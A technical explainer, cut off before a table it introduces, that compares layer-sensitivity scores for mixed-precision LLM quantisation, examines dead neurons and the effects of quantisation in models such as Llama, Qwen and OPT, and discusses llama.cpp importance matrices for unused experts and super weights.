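ubergarm set the paper's LIM ranking for Llama-2-13B beside llama.cpp's statistics for the chat version of the model. The ranking puts layers 1, 2 and 40 highest (0, 1 and 39 in llama.cpp's numbering). ubergarm saw no match with the entropy or ZD columns.

The mismatch does not show that either measurement is wrong. A match would have been surprising, because llama.cpp's two columns describe only the inputs of one tensor, not what the whole layer does with its input. A layer with perfectly even inputs could change the main vector a great deal or hardly at all. The text also differed, since ubergarm used Wikipedia and Dumitru and colleagues used old books.

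LIM conflicts more directly with Σ(Act²). The largest sums are mostly in the second half of the model, but nineteen of the twenty layers with the highest LIM are in the first half. Layer 30 (in llama.cpp's numbering) has the largest sum but ranks 37th out of 40 by LIM. Both rankings have some experimental support, but EAddario tested the sums on a different model, and no test has compared the two rankings on the same model.

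### Nine scores at three bits per weight

Zhang and colleagues compared nine scores on newer models, with half of each model's layers at 4 bits and the other half at 2. Five of the scores use only the weights:

- The first is the total squared rounding error.
- EWQ is the entropy of the weights after a softmax. Most weights are close to zero, so the softmax makes their shares almost equal and the entropy hardly differs between layers.
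- ZD is the share described above, with a low share taken as a sign of sensitivity.
- KurtBoost uses kurtosis, which is 3 for a bell curve and higher for distributions with more extreme values. It gives priority to layers where kurtosis jumps.
- NSDS, the group's own score, combines kurtosis with the size and evenness of the weights' singular values. It gives more weight to directions that respond to specific inputs or strongly affect the token probabilities.

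NSDS converts its two parts into numbers P₁ and P₂ between 0 and 1, and combines them as P₁ + P₂ − P₁P₂. A layer with values of 0.9 and 0.2 therefore scores 0.92, where an average would give 0.55, so one high value is enough for a layer to be given more bits.

The table gives the resulting perplexities, measured on WikiText-2 for the 7B and 8B models and averaged over two texts for the larger models.

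| Score | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-2-13B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unquantised model | 6.24 | 5.67 | 6.85 | 7.22 |
| Rounding error | 9.22 | 9.38 | 11.65 | 10.62 |
| EWQ | 8.38 | 7.61 | 11.48 | 11.13 |
| ZD | 8.42 | 7.98 | 9.23 | 10.25 |
| KurtBoost | 7.74 | 7.51 | 9.84 | 10.41 |
| NSDS | 7.25 | 7.11 | 8.61 | 9.96 |

NSDS did best on all four models. Among the older scores, KurtBoost did best on both Llama models and ZD on both Qwen models. Rounding error alone did worst on three of the four models, presumably because it doesn't account for how later layers affect the error.

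The other four scores, LIM, LSAQ, LLM-MQ and LieQ, need calibration text. In average accuracy, NSDS beat them on three models and came second on Llama-3.1-8B, within half a point of LIM. But LIM came last on Qwen2.5-7B, and it had also failed on Qwen2-7B in the earlier tests. LLM-MQ was second on Llama-2-13B but fell behind on Qwen2.5-14B. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such scores depend on how well the calibration text suits the model, but they did not test this by varying the text.

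Most of this evidence is indirect, because it comes from the finished model and not from quantising layers one at a time. But Zhang and colleagues also plotted the damage from quantising single layers against the two parts of NSDS. Quantising some layers with few extreme weights still did a lot of damage, which explains why a score based only on extreme weights can fail.

### Two layers whose costs do not add up

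All nine scores treat each layer separately, but a rounding error in one layer changes the input to every later layer. Suppose a model has two layers, each of which multiplies its input by one weight. The weights are 2 and 5, so an input of 1 gives an output of 10. Rounding changes the first weight to 2.2 and the second to 6, and the loss is the squared error in the output.

| Rounded layers | Weights | Output | Loss |
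|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 and 5 | 10 | 0 |
| First | 2.2 and 5 | 11 | 1 |
| Second | 2 and 6 | 12 | 4 |
| Both | 2.2 and 6 | 13.2 | 10.24 |

The increases in loss from quantising each layer alone add up to 5, but quantising both together increases the loss by more than 10. Both errors push the output upwards, and the loss squares their combined effect. The second layer also multiplies the first layer's error by 6 instead of 5.

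If rounding had lowered the second weight to 4, the loss from that layer alone would still be 4, but rounding both layers would give an output of 8.8 and a loss of 1.44. Rounding the first layer therefore raises the loss by 1 if the second weight is exact and by 6.24 if it is too high, but lowers the loss by 2.56 if it is too low. A single score for the first layer cannot predict the change in loss in all three cases.

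Real layers also contain attention and gates, which can respond abruptly to a changed input. *IterQuant* (Jeong, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that scores based on one layer at a time therefore become less accurate as more of the model is quantised.

### Averaging over many orders

Zhao, Derakhshan and colleagues (2026), in *CoopQ*, measure each layer's effect on the loss under many different combinations of bit widths for the other layers. They start with all layers at 4 bits, lower them to 2 bits one at a time in a random order, and record the change in loss at each step. They repeat this for 100 random orders and average the results for each layer. The average approximates the layer's Shapley value, a concept from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players.

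In the two-layer example, the layers can be quantised in only two orders. Quantising the first layer adds 1 to the damage if it is done first and 6.24 if it is done second, an average of 3.62. Quantising the second layer adds 4 if it is done first and 9.24 if it is done second, an average of 6.62. The two averages sum to 10.24, the damage from quantising both layers.

Zhao and colleagues compared CoopQ with four simpler scores on six models. One of the four is the activation norm, the square root of a layer's summed squared activations. It is the closest of them to llama.cpp's Σ(Act²). The table shows WikiText-2 perplexities after GPTQ quantisation to averages of 3.0 to 3.5 bits.

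| Model | Activation norm | LLM-MQ | LIM | ZD | CoopQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 72.4 | 79.8 | 50.4 | 83.0 | 25.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.8 | 25.0 | 41.2 | 31.4 | 22.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 61.4 | 70.8 | 58.1 | 55.6 | 33.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.1 | 77.8 | 49.7 | 45.0 | 28.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.7 | 94.2 | 86.4 | 152.6 | 54.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.8 | 42.9 | 57.8 | 77.3 | 28.5 |

The full results include 72 comparisons across three quantisers and four ranges of precision. CoopQ had the lowest perplexity in 67 of them. Among the simpler scores, LIM was best in 29 comparisons, LLM-MQ in 20, the activation norm in 15 and ZD in 8. The best simple score depended on the quantiser as well as the model. LIM was best in 14 of 24 comparisons with Quanto but in only 6 of 24 with GPTQ.

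Half of LLM-MQ's wins came on Gemma-2-9B. At 3.5 to 3.99 bits it even beat CoopQ there with all three quantisers (with GPTQ, a perplexity of 16.8 against 22.0). At least three quarters of the layers are at 4 bits in that range, so the model is relatively close to the original, on which LLM-MQ computes its gradients. But LLM-MQ's good results in this range do not hold for other models. With Quanto, it gave Qwen3-8B a perplexity of 246, against 38 for LIM.

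The tests of two simple scores, ZD and the activation norm, may have been unfair. The preprint *IMPQ* (Zhao, Derakhshan and colleagues, 2025) treats a high ZD as a sign of importance, while Zhang and colleagues do the opposite, so the two groups' ZD results are for opposite rankings. *IMPQ* also describes a large activation norm as a sign of importance, but its printed formula divides the smallest norm in the model by the layer's own norm, which gives large norms low scores. If the experiments used this formula, the activation norm results are for the reverse of the intended ranking.

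The size of CoopQ's lead is also hard to interpret. Many of the perplexities are above 1,000, and a model that bad is useless whichever score was used to choose its layers. With the quantiser HQQ, CoopQ's mix for Llama-3.1-8B had a perplexity of 22.9 at 3.0 to 3.5 bits. Zhang and colleagues also used HQQ, at 3 bits, and got a perplexity of 9.2 with their worst layer score. The quantiser's settings, such as the number of weights that share a scale, probably matter more here than the choice of score.

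CoopQ also estimates how each pair of layers interacts, from how the damage caused by quantising them varies with the order in which layers are quantised. These estimates make little difference to the results. On Llama-3.2-3B, average perplexity was 2,790 with the pair terms at half strength, 2,810 without them and 2,830 at full strength. Zhao and colleagues suggest that each layer's average damage across orders already captures most of the interaction. CoopQ's advantage may therefore come from measuring real losses in partly quantised models. These measurements took about 18 hours on one GPU for Llama-3.1-8B.

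### Gradients from the quantised model

Computing a gradient takes much less time than measuring the loss thousands of times. Li, Chou and colleagues (2026) tested in *ScaleBITS* whether gradients can replace those measurements. They quantised a whole model, restored one layer at a time to a higher precision, and recorded how much the loss changed. They then estimated the same changes by multiplying gradients by rounding errors, once with gradients from the original model, as in LLM-MQ, and once with gradients from the quantised model.

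Gradients from the quantised model ranked the layers correctly but overestimated the differences in loss. Gradients from the original model gave no meaningful ranking.

The two-layer example behaves the same way. The loss is at its minimum at the original weights, so the gradient there is zero and predicts no damage from quantising either layer. At the rounded weights, 2.2 and 6, the gradient predicts that restoring the first layer would lower the loss by 7.68 and restoring the second by 14.08. The actual reductions are 6.24 and 9.24, so the gradient overestimates both but ranks the layers correctly.

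For a single weight in row i and column j of a tensor, the estimate of Li and colleagues on one token is a product of three factors:

$$s_{ij}=|g_i|\,|x_j|\,|\Delta W_{ij}|$$

Here x_j is the activation of the input channel, ΔW_ij is the rounding error, and g_i is the gradient of the loss with respect to the tensor's i-th output. An importance score reflects only the middle factor, so it cannot identify the rows with large gradients. In Gemma-2-9B, Li and colleagues found the sensitive weights concentrated in a few rows as well as a few columns.

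ScaleBITS uses these estimates to give each small block of weights between 1 and 8 bits, and recalculates the gradients as the precisions change. At about 2.1 bits per weight, Llama 3 8B had a perplexity of 11.8 with ScaleBITS, compared with 66 with SliM-LLM, which sets precision using weights and activations, and 340 with GPTQ at uniform precision. At 3.1 bits, the perplexities were close, at 6.63, 6.85 and 6.92 respectively. Some of the gain at low precision must come from the small blocks, since SliM-LLM varies precision only within each layer.

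IterQuant starts at 6 bits and at each step tries removing one bit from each group of tensors, measures the perplexity of the partly quantised model, and keeps the least harmful change. On Llama-3.2-1B, its average accuracy near 4 bits was 2.8% higher than that of PMP, a method that quantises one layer at a time and leaves the others at full precision. PMP often did worse than giving every layer the same precision. However, PMP also uses noise in the model's outputs as its measure of damage, while IterQuant uses perplexity, so Jeong and colleagues' comparison doesn't show which difference between the methods raised the accuracy.

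### The ends and the middle of the model

The rankings agree most on layers near the start and end of a model. LIM ranks the first two layers and the last one highest in Llama-2-13B. Zhao and colleagues found the first and last layers highly sensitive in different models, even with only 10 random orders. In Llama 3 8B at 3 bits, Li and colleagues found the second and last layers most sensitive. Giving extra bits to the first and last few layers is therefore a reasonable default, and it needs no calibration text.

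Scores differ more on the middle layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, NSDS gives high scores to the early layers, some in the lower middle and the last few. In Qwen2.5-7B, many of the high scores are in the upper middle, the region that LIM usually ranks lowest. This may be why LIM did so badly on that model. NSDS has the best record among the scores that take little compute, but only in its developers' own tests, at around 3 bits and on models of up to 14 billion weights. Losses or gradients from the partly quantised model are a safer basis for ranking the middle layers, especially below 4 bits.

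## Which neurons look unused, and does quantisation change them?

A score for a whole layer averages over thousands of neurons, and some of them may do nothing. A neuron that always stays at zero would be easy to compress, since rounding its ffn_down weights does no harm. In the Llama, Qwen and Mistral models that researchers have checked, almost no neuron stays close to zero on every token, and rounding the weights to 4 bits hardly changes how many do. A similar count doesn't establish that the same neurons are inactive before and after rounding, or that the active ones still serve the same function.

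### Three measurements called sparsity

llama.cpp's share active depends on each channel's average over a text. A dead neuron is one that stays at or near zero on every token of a text. Activation sparsity is the share of single activations at or near zero, and different neurons may be quiet on different tokens. Four invented neurons show how far these measurements can disagree.

| Neuron | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Importance score | Active in llama.cpp? | Always exactly 0? | Always within ±0.1? |
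|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no | yes | yes |
| B | 0.002 | −0.001 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.0000045 | no | no | yes |
| C | 0.05 | −0.08 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.0034 | yes | no | yes |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | yes | no | no |

Half of these neurons are active by llama.cpp's threshold of 0.00001. A quarter are dead if "dead" means exactly zero, and three quarters are dead if it means within ±0.1. Seven of the sixteen single activations (44%) are exactly zero, and fifteen (94%) lie within ±0.1. Neuron C is active by llama.cpp's threshold but dead by the ±0.1 definition. Neuron B would also be active with the lower threshold of 0.000001 that EAddario first described.

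Conversely, llama.cpp can count a neuron as inactive when it is not dead. If a neuron has one activation of 1.5 in ubergarm's 335,360 tokens and zeros everywhere else, its score is 0.0000067, which is low enough for llama.cpp to count it as inactive.

A model can have high activation sparsity without having many dead neurons. *BitSparse* (2026) measured the feed-forward layers of Nemotron-H-8B, an Nvidia model whose activation function sets every negative value to zero. On average, 92.7% of the activations were zero, and the share never fell below 91.8% in 256 batches. Those figures would be the same whether 92.7% of the neurons were permanently dead or every neuron fired on 7.3% of tokens. A program could delete permanently dead neurons, but it could only skip the others token by token. *Resting Neurons, Active Insights* (2025) describes this kind of skipping, which sets small activations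 to zero for the current input and removes no weights.

### Dead neurons in the OPT models

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, searched for dead neurons, meaning ones that never activated on their test data, in OPT, a family of models from Meta with 125 million to 66 billion weights. OPT uses the activation function ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, so they needed no threshold to decide whether a neuron was inactive. They ran more than 20 million tokens through the models, including Wikipedia articles, Reddit posts, program code, mathematics, court opinions and medical abstracts. In some layers of the largest model, over 70% of the neurons were dead. The dead neurons were all in the first half of the network, and larger models had more of them.

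Many of the other neurons in the first half respond to very few tokens. Voita and colleagues found 5,351 neurons in the largest model that each detect between one and five tokens, mostly variants of a single word. One detects "weather" with and without a capital letter, so it would look dead on any text that doesn't contain the word. Voita and colleagues acknowledge that some of the neurons they counted as dead may respond to patterns too rare to occur in their 20 million tokens.

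*Neurons in Large Language Models: Dead, N-gram, Positional* describes neurons in OPT models that depend on a token's position more than on its content, including some that activate only at the first few positions. A neuron that fired only after position 512 would have a score of zero in an importance matrix made from llama.cpp's default chunks of 512 tokens, whatever the text. This may matter less for newer models, most of which encode position differently from OPT.

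*Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) uses a weaker definition of "dead" than Voita and colleagues, counting a neuron as dead if it stays at zero for one training step, or about a million tokens. More than 30% of neurons met this definition at the recommended strength of a penalty that pushes activations towards zero. Some of them would probably have fired on as much text as Voita and colleagues used.

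The weights can give better evidence that a neuron is unused, because they don't depend on which texts the researchers chose. *Stochastic activations* (2025) reports that many rows of a feed-forward tensor in a model with 1.5 billion weights had less than a thousandth of the average row's length. Multiplying such a row by a normalised input gives a value close to zero on any text. But this check misses neurons that have weights of ordinary size and respond only to something that never occurs.

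### The threshold and the activation function

Current models mostly use SiLU or GELU, which are similar functions. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) notes that these do not produce strictly zero activations. Counting dead neurons therefore requires a threshold. The effect of a ±0.1 threshold depends heavily on the function, as the outputs for three negative inputs show.

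| Input | ReLU | GELU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | −0.16 | −0.27 |
| −2 | 0 | −0.05 | −0.24 |
| −4 | 0 | −0.0001 | −0.07 |

A neuron with an input of −2 on every token is dead under ReLU and GELU but not under SiLU. GELU's output is below −0.1 for inputs between about −1.5 and −0.25, while SiLU's output is below −0.1 for inputs between about −3.5 and −0.23. A SiLU neuron counts as dead only if its input is outside this wider range on every token, so even if two models had identical inputs to their activation functions, the one with SiLU would have fewer dead neurons.

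### Singh and Sajjad's counts

Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, expected quantisation to increase the number of dead neurons. They tested Phi-2, Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and the 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5, and added OPT-6.7B as an example of a ReLU model. They compared each 16-bit model with 8-bit and 4-bit versions made with the bitsandbytes library. The 4-bit versions used NF4, a format whose sixteen values are spaced to suit weights that follow a bell curve.

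To save computation, the study examined only the first, middle and last layers. In OPT, a neuron counted as dead if its activation was zero throughout the dataset; in the other models, its activation only had to stay within ±0.1. The texts came from five question-answering and classification datasets, which the models answered with a single token.

They also counted neurons with high attribution, meaning a large estimated contribution to the model's answer. They estimated this with integrated gradients, which adds up gradients as the input changes from a neutral baseline to the real text. Because this method takes a lot of computation, they applied it only to BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and left out OPT. The table gives the share of dead neurons in the first layer and the total number of high-attribution neurons across all three layers.

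| Model | Dead, 16-bit | Dead, 8-bit | Dead, 4-bit | High attribution, 16-bit | High attribution, 8-bit | High attribution, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 23.35% | 23.45% | 23.43% | – | – | – |
| Phi-2 | 21.51% | 21.52% | 21.46% | 966 | 1,154 | 1,104 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.05% | 0.04% | 0.05% | 1,280 | 1,279 | 1,393 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 4,693 | 5,100 | 4,942 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 4,111 | 3,878 | 3,765 |
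| Mistral-7B | 0.02% | 0.01% | 0.02% | 1,487 | 1,479 | 1,113 |

The number of dead neurons barely changes. Each layer of OPT-6.7B has 16,384 neurons, so the rise from 23.35% to 23.43% in the first layer is about 13 more dead neurons. In the middle layer, the share rises from 0.24% to 0.35%, or about 18 neurons. All the other changes in the middle and last layers are smaller.

Singh and Sajjad suggest that the Llama, Qwen and Mistral models have so few dead neurons because they use SiLU. Phi-2 supports this, since it uses GELU and over 21% of the neurons in its first layer are dead. Singh and Sajjad describe the values they measured as outputs of the activation function. In a gated model, this output is the SiLU value before multiplication by the up value, so it isn't the neuron's full activation. For example, a SiLU value of 0.09 is within the threshold, but with an up value of 20 the neuron's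 activation would be 1.8. Their figures for gated models are therefore not directly comparable with llama.cpp's statistics for ffn_down.

A stable number of dead neurons is also poor evidence that a model still works well. The 8-bit version of Phi-2 was 17% less accurate at classifying film reviews than the 16-bit version, although the share of dead neurons in its first layer differed by only 0.01 percentage points. In most other cases, accuracy fell by 1–4%.

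### Why attribution counts move in both directions

At 4 bits, the number of high-attribution neurons falls by 25% in Mistral-7B and rises by 5% in Qwen2.5-3B. Singh and Sajjad propose that small models need more neurons to make up for rounding, while large models lose some of the many neurons they normally use. They note that Llama-2-7B doesn't fit this explanation. Five models with one exception are weak evidence for a rule about size.

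The results for individual layers make the explanation even less convincing. In Mistral-7B, the count falls from 513 to 142 in the first layer but rises from 936 to 951 in the middle layer. In the first layer of Qwen2.5-7B, it is 816 at 16 bits, 439 at 8 bits and 700 at 4 bits. If rounding steadily suppressed neurons, 4-bit rounding should suppress more of them than 8-bit rounding.

Part of the variation may come from the counting method, which included a neuron if its attribution exceeded 80% of the largest in its layer for at least one question. Suppose a layer has four neurons, with attributions of 1.00, 0.85, 0.82 and 0.50 for one question. The cut-off is 0.80, so three neurons pass. If quantisation raises only the largest attribution, to 1.10, the cut-off rises to 0.88 and the count falls from three to one.

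The same problem affects their measurement of redundancy, which counts pairs of neurons whose activations have a correlation above 0.8. A pair that moves from 0.79 to 0.81 adds one to the total even though it has hardly changed. They expected rounding to make more neurons behave alike. The number of such pairs rose from 21,644 to 23,315 in the 4-bit version of Llama-2-7B, but fell from 907,352 to 781,583 in Phi-2.

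### Whether the same neurons remain

The number of dead neurons can stay the same even if quantisation completely changes which neurons are dead. If neurons 1 to 100 are dead before quantisation and neurons 101 to 200 are dead afterwards, the count is 100 both times. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) raise a similar objection to drawing conclusions from Singh and Sajjad's counts, arguing that a stable number of inactive neurons doesn't show that the model's individual features are intact.

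Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Through a Compressed Lens*, came closer to tracking particular neurons. They scored each neuron by how much it raised the log-probability of the correct answer to a factual question, and used the 300th-highest score in the original model as a threshold. They then counted the neurons in the quantised model that exceeded it. The number fell in both Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, mainly in the last layers.

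This result shows that contributions shrank, but the strongest 300 neurons could still be the same ones in the same order. If every score fell by 5%, fewer neurons would pass the fixed cut-off, but the ranking would not change. Wang and colleagues also chose four kinds of fact on which accuracy had dropped noticeably, such as the names of a person's parents. Lower contributions to the correct answer are unsurprising when the model gives that answer less often. The affected layers also differed between models. The total contribution of the last two layers fell in Qwen2.5-7B, while in Llama3-8B it fell in the middle-to-late layers and rose in the final ones.

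In *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared the most active neurons in the original and 4-bit models. They used facts that the original model recalled correctly and the 4-bit version got wrong. For each fact, they listed the 1% of neurons in each layer with the largest activations, measured at the input of ffn_down. They compared the two models' lists using the Jaccard index, the number of neurons in both lists divided by the number that appear in either list.

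The overlap index remained high at 4 bits but fell to about 0.1 at 2 bits. In Llama-3.1-8B, each list has about 143 of a layer's 14,336 neurons, so an index of 0.1 means the two lists share only about 26. The drop may come from the gates, because rounding to 2 bits reversed the sign of more than 30% of the gate values. In the 4-bit model, the output of the feed-forward layers still had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the original output, even on facts the model got wrong.

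Zhou and colleagues also set the main vector to zero at one layer and one token position at a time. This did the most harm in nearly the same places in the 4-bit model as in the original, but the 2-bit model showed no clear pattern. So the 4-bit model probably still recalls facts by the same route, but less precisely. The 2-bit results come from GPTQ, and Zhou and colleagues caution that the kind of failure does not depend strictly on the number of bits. A better 2-bit method might preserve more of the original neurons.

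### Rankings and lists of components

Quantisation can change which components rank highest even when it barely changes the overall ranking. Chen, Kuo and Ou (2026), in *Global Ranks Survive, Selected Heads Shift*, studied attention heads, the parallel units into which a layer divides its attention. They ranked the heads of three small models by how much attention each gave to the first token of a text. After 4-bit quantisation with NF4, the new ranking had a correlation of at least 0.98 with the original. But the top 10% of heads before and after quantisation had a Jaccard index of only 0.62 to 0.79, because small changes near the cut-off move heads into or out of the set.

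A high correlation across the whole model can also hide a failure in one layer. In layer 22 of Qwen2.5-0.5B, the correlation between the old and new order was 0.03. The whole-model correlation stayed high because quantisation preserved the large differences between layers.

Changing the text can affect which heads rank as important more than quantising the model does. When Chen and colleagues quantised Qwen2.5-1.5B, 30 of the top 34 heads stayed in the top 34. When they instead left the model at 16 bits and switched from ordinary web text to long documents with questions, only 18 did. In Llama-3.2-1B, both changes had small effects. Anyone who identifies important heads in the original model should therefore check them again in the quantised one, using text similar to what the model will process.

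Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, studied patterns of activation across many coordinates using a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that describes the main vector as a combination of a few features from a large collection, some of which researchers can interpret. Duan kept the autoencoder fixed while quantising the model, and counted a feature as surviving if its activations correlated above 0.9 with the original ones on the same tokens. In Gemma-2-2B, 99% of features survived at 8 bits, 81% at 7, 51% at 6 and 12% at 4.

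These figures also depend on the threshold for counting a feature as surviving. In the smaller Pythia-70M at 6 bits, 80% of features survive with a cut-off of 0.8, 62% with 0.9 and 44% with 0.95. The quantiser was cruder than the ones in common use, with a single scale for each row of weights. At 4 bits, it raised Gemma's perplexity by 46%, so a typical 4-bit file might lose far fewer features.

Duan's main point is that perplexity improved by 5.6% at 7 bits even though 19% of the features had fallen below the cut-off. The improvement is doubtful evidence because Gemma's perplexity was already 459 before quantisation, or 46 when Duan gave it longer contexts. Both values are far too high for a model of this size working normally on Wikipedia text. The comparison of features is more informative because it doesn't rely on perplexity.

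Features with the highest peak activation were the most likely to survive quantisation. At 6 bits, 92% of the top quarter of Gemma's features survived, but only 5% of the bottom quarter. Rounding adds errors of roughly similar size to many features, so weak activations are more easily obscured. Once Duan accounted for strength, features that fired rarely were no more fragile than those that fired often, but an importance score cannot separate strength from frequency.

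### What silence on a calibration text can show

A neuron that fires on average once in a million tokens has about a 72% chance of never firing in a text as long as ubergarm's 335,360 tokens. It would almost certainly fire in 20 million tokens of similar text. A longer text therefore gives better evidence about rare events, provided that they can occur in that kind of text. English prose of any length won't activate a neuron that responds only to Georgian script, and Wikipedia won't activate one that responds to the markers between chat turns.

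Reports of complete coverage can therefore mislead. *Importance matrix (imatrix) for Qwen3.8-27B*, by pugant, reports that calibration on 131,000 tokens of coding sessions, Italian prose and source code covered all 496 tensors. In a model without routed experts, every token passes through every layer, so almost any text would cover the same tensors. The coverage figure doesn't measure how many neurons for Georgian or chemistry stayed inactive.

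When llama.cpp chooses scales, it ignores errors in a neuron's column if the neuron has a score of zero. It still rounds the neuron's weights on the same grid as their neighbours, so the damage is usually limited. Deleting the neuron would be much riskier, because the model would lose the neuron's whole contribution whenever a later text activated it.

Gupta and colleagues cite earlier studies in which compression most harmed performance on rare examples, lower-resource languages and tasks that require a lot of knowledge. Typical calibration text represents these cases worst, which may explain the losses, but rare abilities may also depend on weak signals that any rounding would disturb. The second explanation would fit the results of Borgersen and Goodwin, who found no clear benefit from calibrating in Norwegian.

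### Experts that receive no tokens

In a model with routed experts, whole groups of neurons can receive no tokens from the calibration data. DeepSeek-R1 has 256 routed experts in most layers and uses eight of them for each token. Even if its router divided the tokens equally, each expert would process only 16 tokens from a 512-token chunk. In practice, some experts get many more than that and others may get none.

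llama.cpp stores a layer's experts together in one large tensor. Until 2025, its importance-matrix format left out the entire tensor if any expert lacked data, even if 95% of them had some. People then could not use the smallest quantisation types for those tensors, because those types need importance scores.

In February 2025, ikawrakow relaxed this rule in ik_llama.cpp, a separate version of the program. If fewer than 5% of a tensor's experts lacked data, the tool kept the tensor and gave every channel of those experts a score of 1. ikawrakow argued that an expert that stays inactive through a large amount of calibration text "cannot be very important".

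The argument is reasonable for average performance on text similar to the calibration text, where a component that never runs can't affect the result. It doesn't extend to languages or tasks missing from the calibration text. An expert that mainly handles Georgian might never run during calibration but be essential to a Georgian user. Giving all of such an expert's channels equal scores is sensible whether or not the argument is right, because the quantiser then treats the channels alike instead of treating the expert's errors as harmless.

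llama.cpp solved the problem with a new file format, proposed by compilade, in *imatrix : use GGUF to store importance matrices* (pull request 9400). The new file has a separate token count for each expert, and a count of zero records that there is no evidence about that expert. llama.cpp then uses neutral scores for it during quantisation.

The separate counts also prevent experts with no data from distorting merged files. Suppose an expert receives no tokens from an English text and 500 from a Georgian one. With separate counts, the merged scores come entirely from the 500 Georgian tokens. If the English file had stored placeholder scores of 1, the merged result would mix those placeholders with real data. compilade gave this as a reason not to fill in missing scores when saving the file.

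An expert with very few tokens is harder to handle, because its count is above zero but its scores are unreliable. In the review of the request, compilade suggested replacing the plain average with

$$\frac{\text{sum of squares}+1}{\text{number of tokens}+1}$$

Suppose an expert has processed one token, with activations of 0 and 3 in two of its channels. The plain averages of the squared activations are 0 and 9, so errors in the first channel get zero weight. The formula gives 0.5 and 5 instead. If the sums of squares reach 0 and 9,000 after a thousand tokens, it gives about 0.001 and 8.99, close to the plain averages. jukofyork pointed out that language researchers had long used the same correction for counts of rare word sequences.

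compilade was unsure how much weight the added 1 should have, and left the idea out of the request. The right amount depends on the size of a tensor's activations. In layer 30 of Llama-2-13B-chat, where ffn_down has a mean score of 0.017, the added 1 would count as much as data from about 58 tokens. In attn_q, with a mean of 0.258, it would count as much as four.

The llama.cpp documentation's only remedy for a missing expert is more data, but one participant in the discussion recommended raising the number of experts that the model uses per token during calibration, so that more of them receive data. This changes the calculation being measured, because experts process tokens that the router would normally send elsewhere, and later layers receive a different mixture of outputs. Another participant, nicoboss, found that even the best calibration texts can miss some experts, and suspected that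 the router had never learned to use them in training. If so, those experts really are unused, but the importance matrix can't distinguish them from experts that the router uses only for unusual text.

Newer models have more experts. *Kimi K3 GGUF* offers two heavily compressed versions of a model with 896 experts, and one version keeps only 832 of them. Removing the other 64 raised measured perplexity from 1.92 to 1.96, with an uncertainty of about 0.05 on each figure. The test used 12 chunks of 512 tokens from Wikipedia, so it would not detect the loss of an expert that the model needs only for other kinds of text.

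## Can extreme activations locate a critical weight?

Extreme activations can locate a critical weight in some models. Llama-7B produces gibberish without one particular weight in an early ffn_down tensor. An extreme activation entering the tensor gives that weight's column, and one leaving it gives the row. An importance matrix records only what enters a tensor, so at best it narrows the search to a column. An activation's size alone is weak evidence that it matters, because some models have enormous activations that researchers can set to zero with almost no effect.

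### One weight in Llama-7B

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, call such a weight a super weight. In Llama-7B, it is at row 3968, column 7003 of the layer 2 ffn_down tensor. They set it to zero and measured accuracy on seven benchmarks and perplexity on Wikitext-2. For comparison, they kept the super weight and removed the 7,000 largest other weights, some of which are larger than it.

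| Llama-7B | Average accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.1 | 5.67 |
| 7,000 other large weights removed | 69.2 | 6.08 |
| Super weight removed | 35.1 | 1,211 |
| Super weight removed, its extreme output restored | 50.1 | 721 |

An average of 35% is close to chance, since most of the benchmarks are multiple-choice. On LAMBADA, where the model must predict the last word of a passage, accuracy fell from 73.5% to 0.5%. Removing the 7,000 other weights lowered accuracy by 3.6 points on LAMBADA and by less than one point on each of the other six benchmarks.

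Without its super weight, the model overuses common words. Given the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%. The damaged model's most likely next word was "the", at 9.0%. Across 500 prompts, the probability of "the" roughly doubled and that of a comma rose about tenfold.

### Finding the row and the column

If a channel's activation and the weight it meets are both extreme, their product dominates the sum that makes up an output coordinate of ffn_down:

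$$y_j=\sum_k w_{jk}\,x_k\;\approx\;w_{jK}\,x_K$$

Here K is the channel with the extreme activation. Suppose x_K is 500 and the weight is 2, so their product is 1,000. If the other roughly 11,000 terms are each about 0.001 in size with random signs, they add up to only about 0.1.

Yu and colleagues run a single prompt through the model and plot the largest input and output of ffn_down in every layer. In Llama-7B, both spike in layer 2. The input spike is in channel 7003, which gives the critical weight's column, and the output spike is in coordinate 3968, which gives its row. They then set that weight to zero and repeat the search until the largest activations have mostly disappeared. Most of the models they examined have no more than three super weights, but Phi-3-mini has six.

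The extreme output, which Yu and colleagues call a super activation, enters the main vector and keeps the same value through the layers that follow. Removing the super weight reduced this activation by 75%. To find out how much of the lost accuracy comes from this reduction, they removed the weight but restored the super activation where it first appears. They estimate that this recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy.

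That estimate may be too high. On two of the seven benchmarks, HellaSwag and Winogrande, the repaired model's printed scores match the original's to the second decimal place, which looks like a copying error. Without those two, the recovery is about 31%. Removing the super weight also raised perplexity. The repair undid about 41% of that increase, but perplexity was still 721, which left the model useless for writing text. The super weight must therefore affect the model in some other way as well, perhaps through ordinary tokens, since it multiplies the same channel for every token.

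### The ffn_down tensor of layer 3 in Llama-2-13B-chat

An importance matrix contains half of the evidence needed to locate a critical weight. The printout that ubergarm posted under EAddario's request shows an extreme input channel in the ffn_down tensor of layer 3 of Llama-2-13B-chat. The table compares this tensor with three other ffn_down tensors from the same model. The last row converts ZD from parts per thousand into a number of channels.

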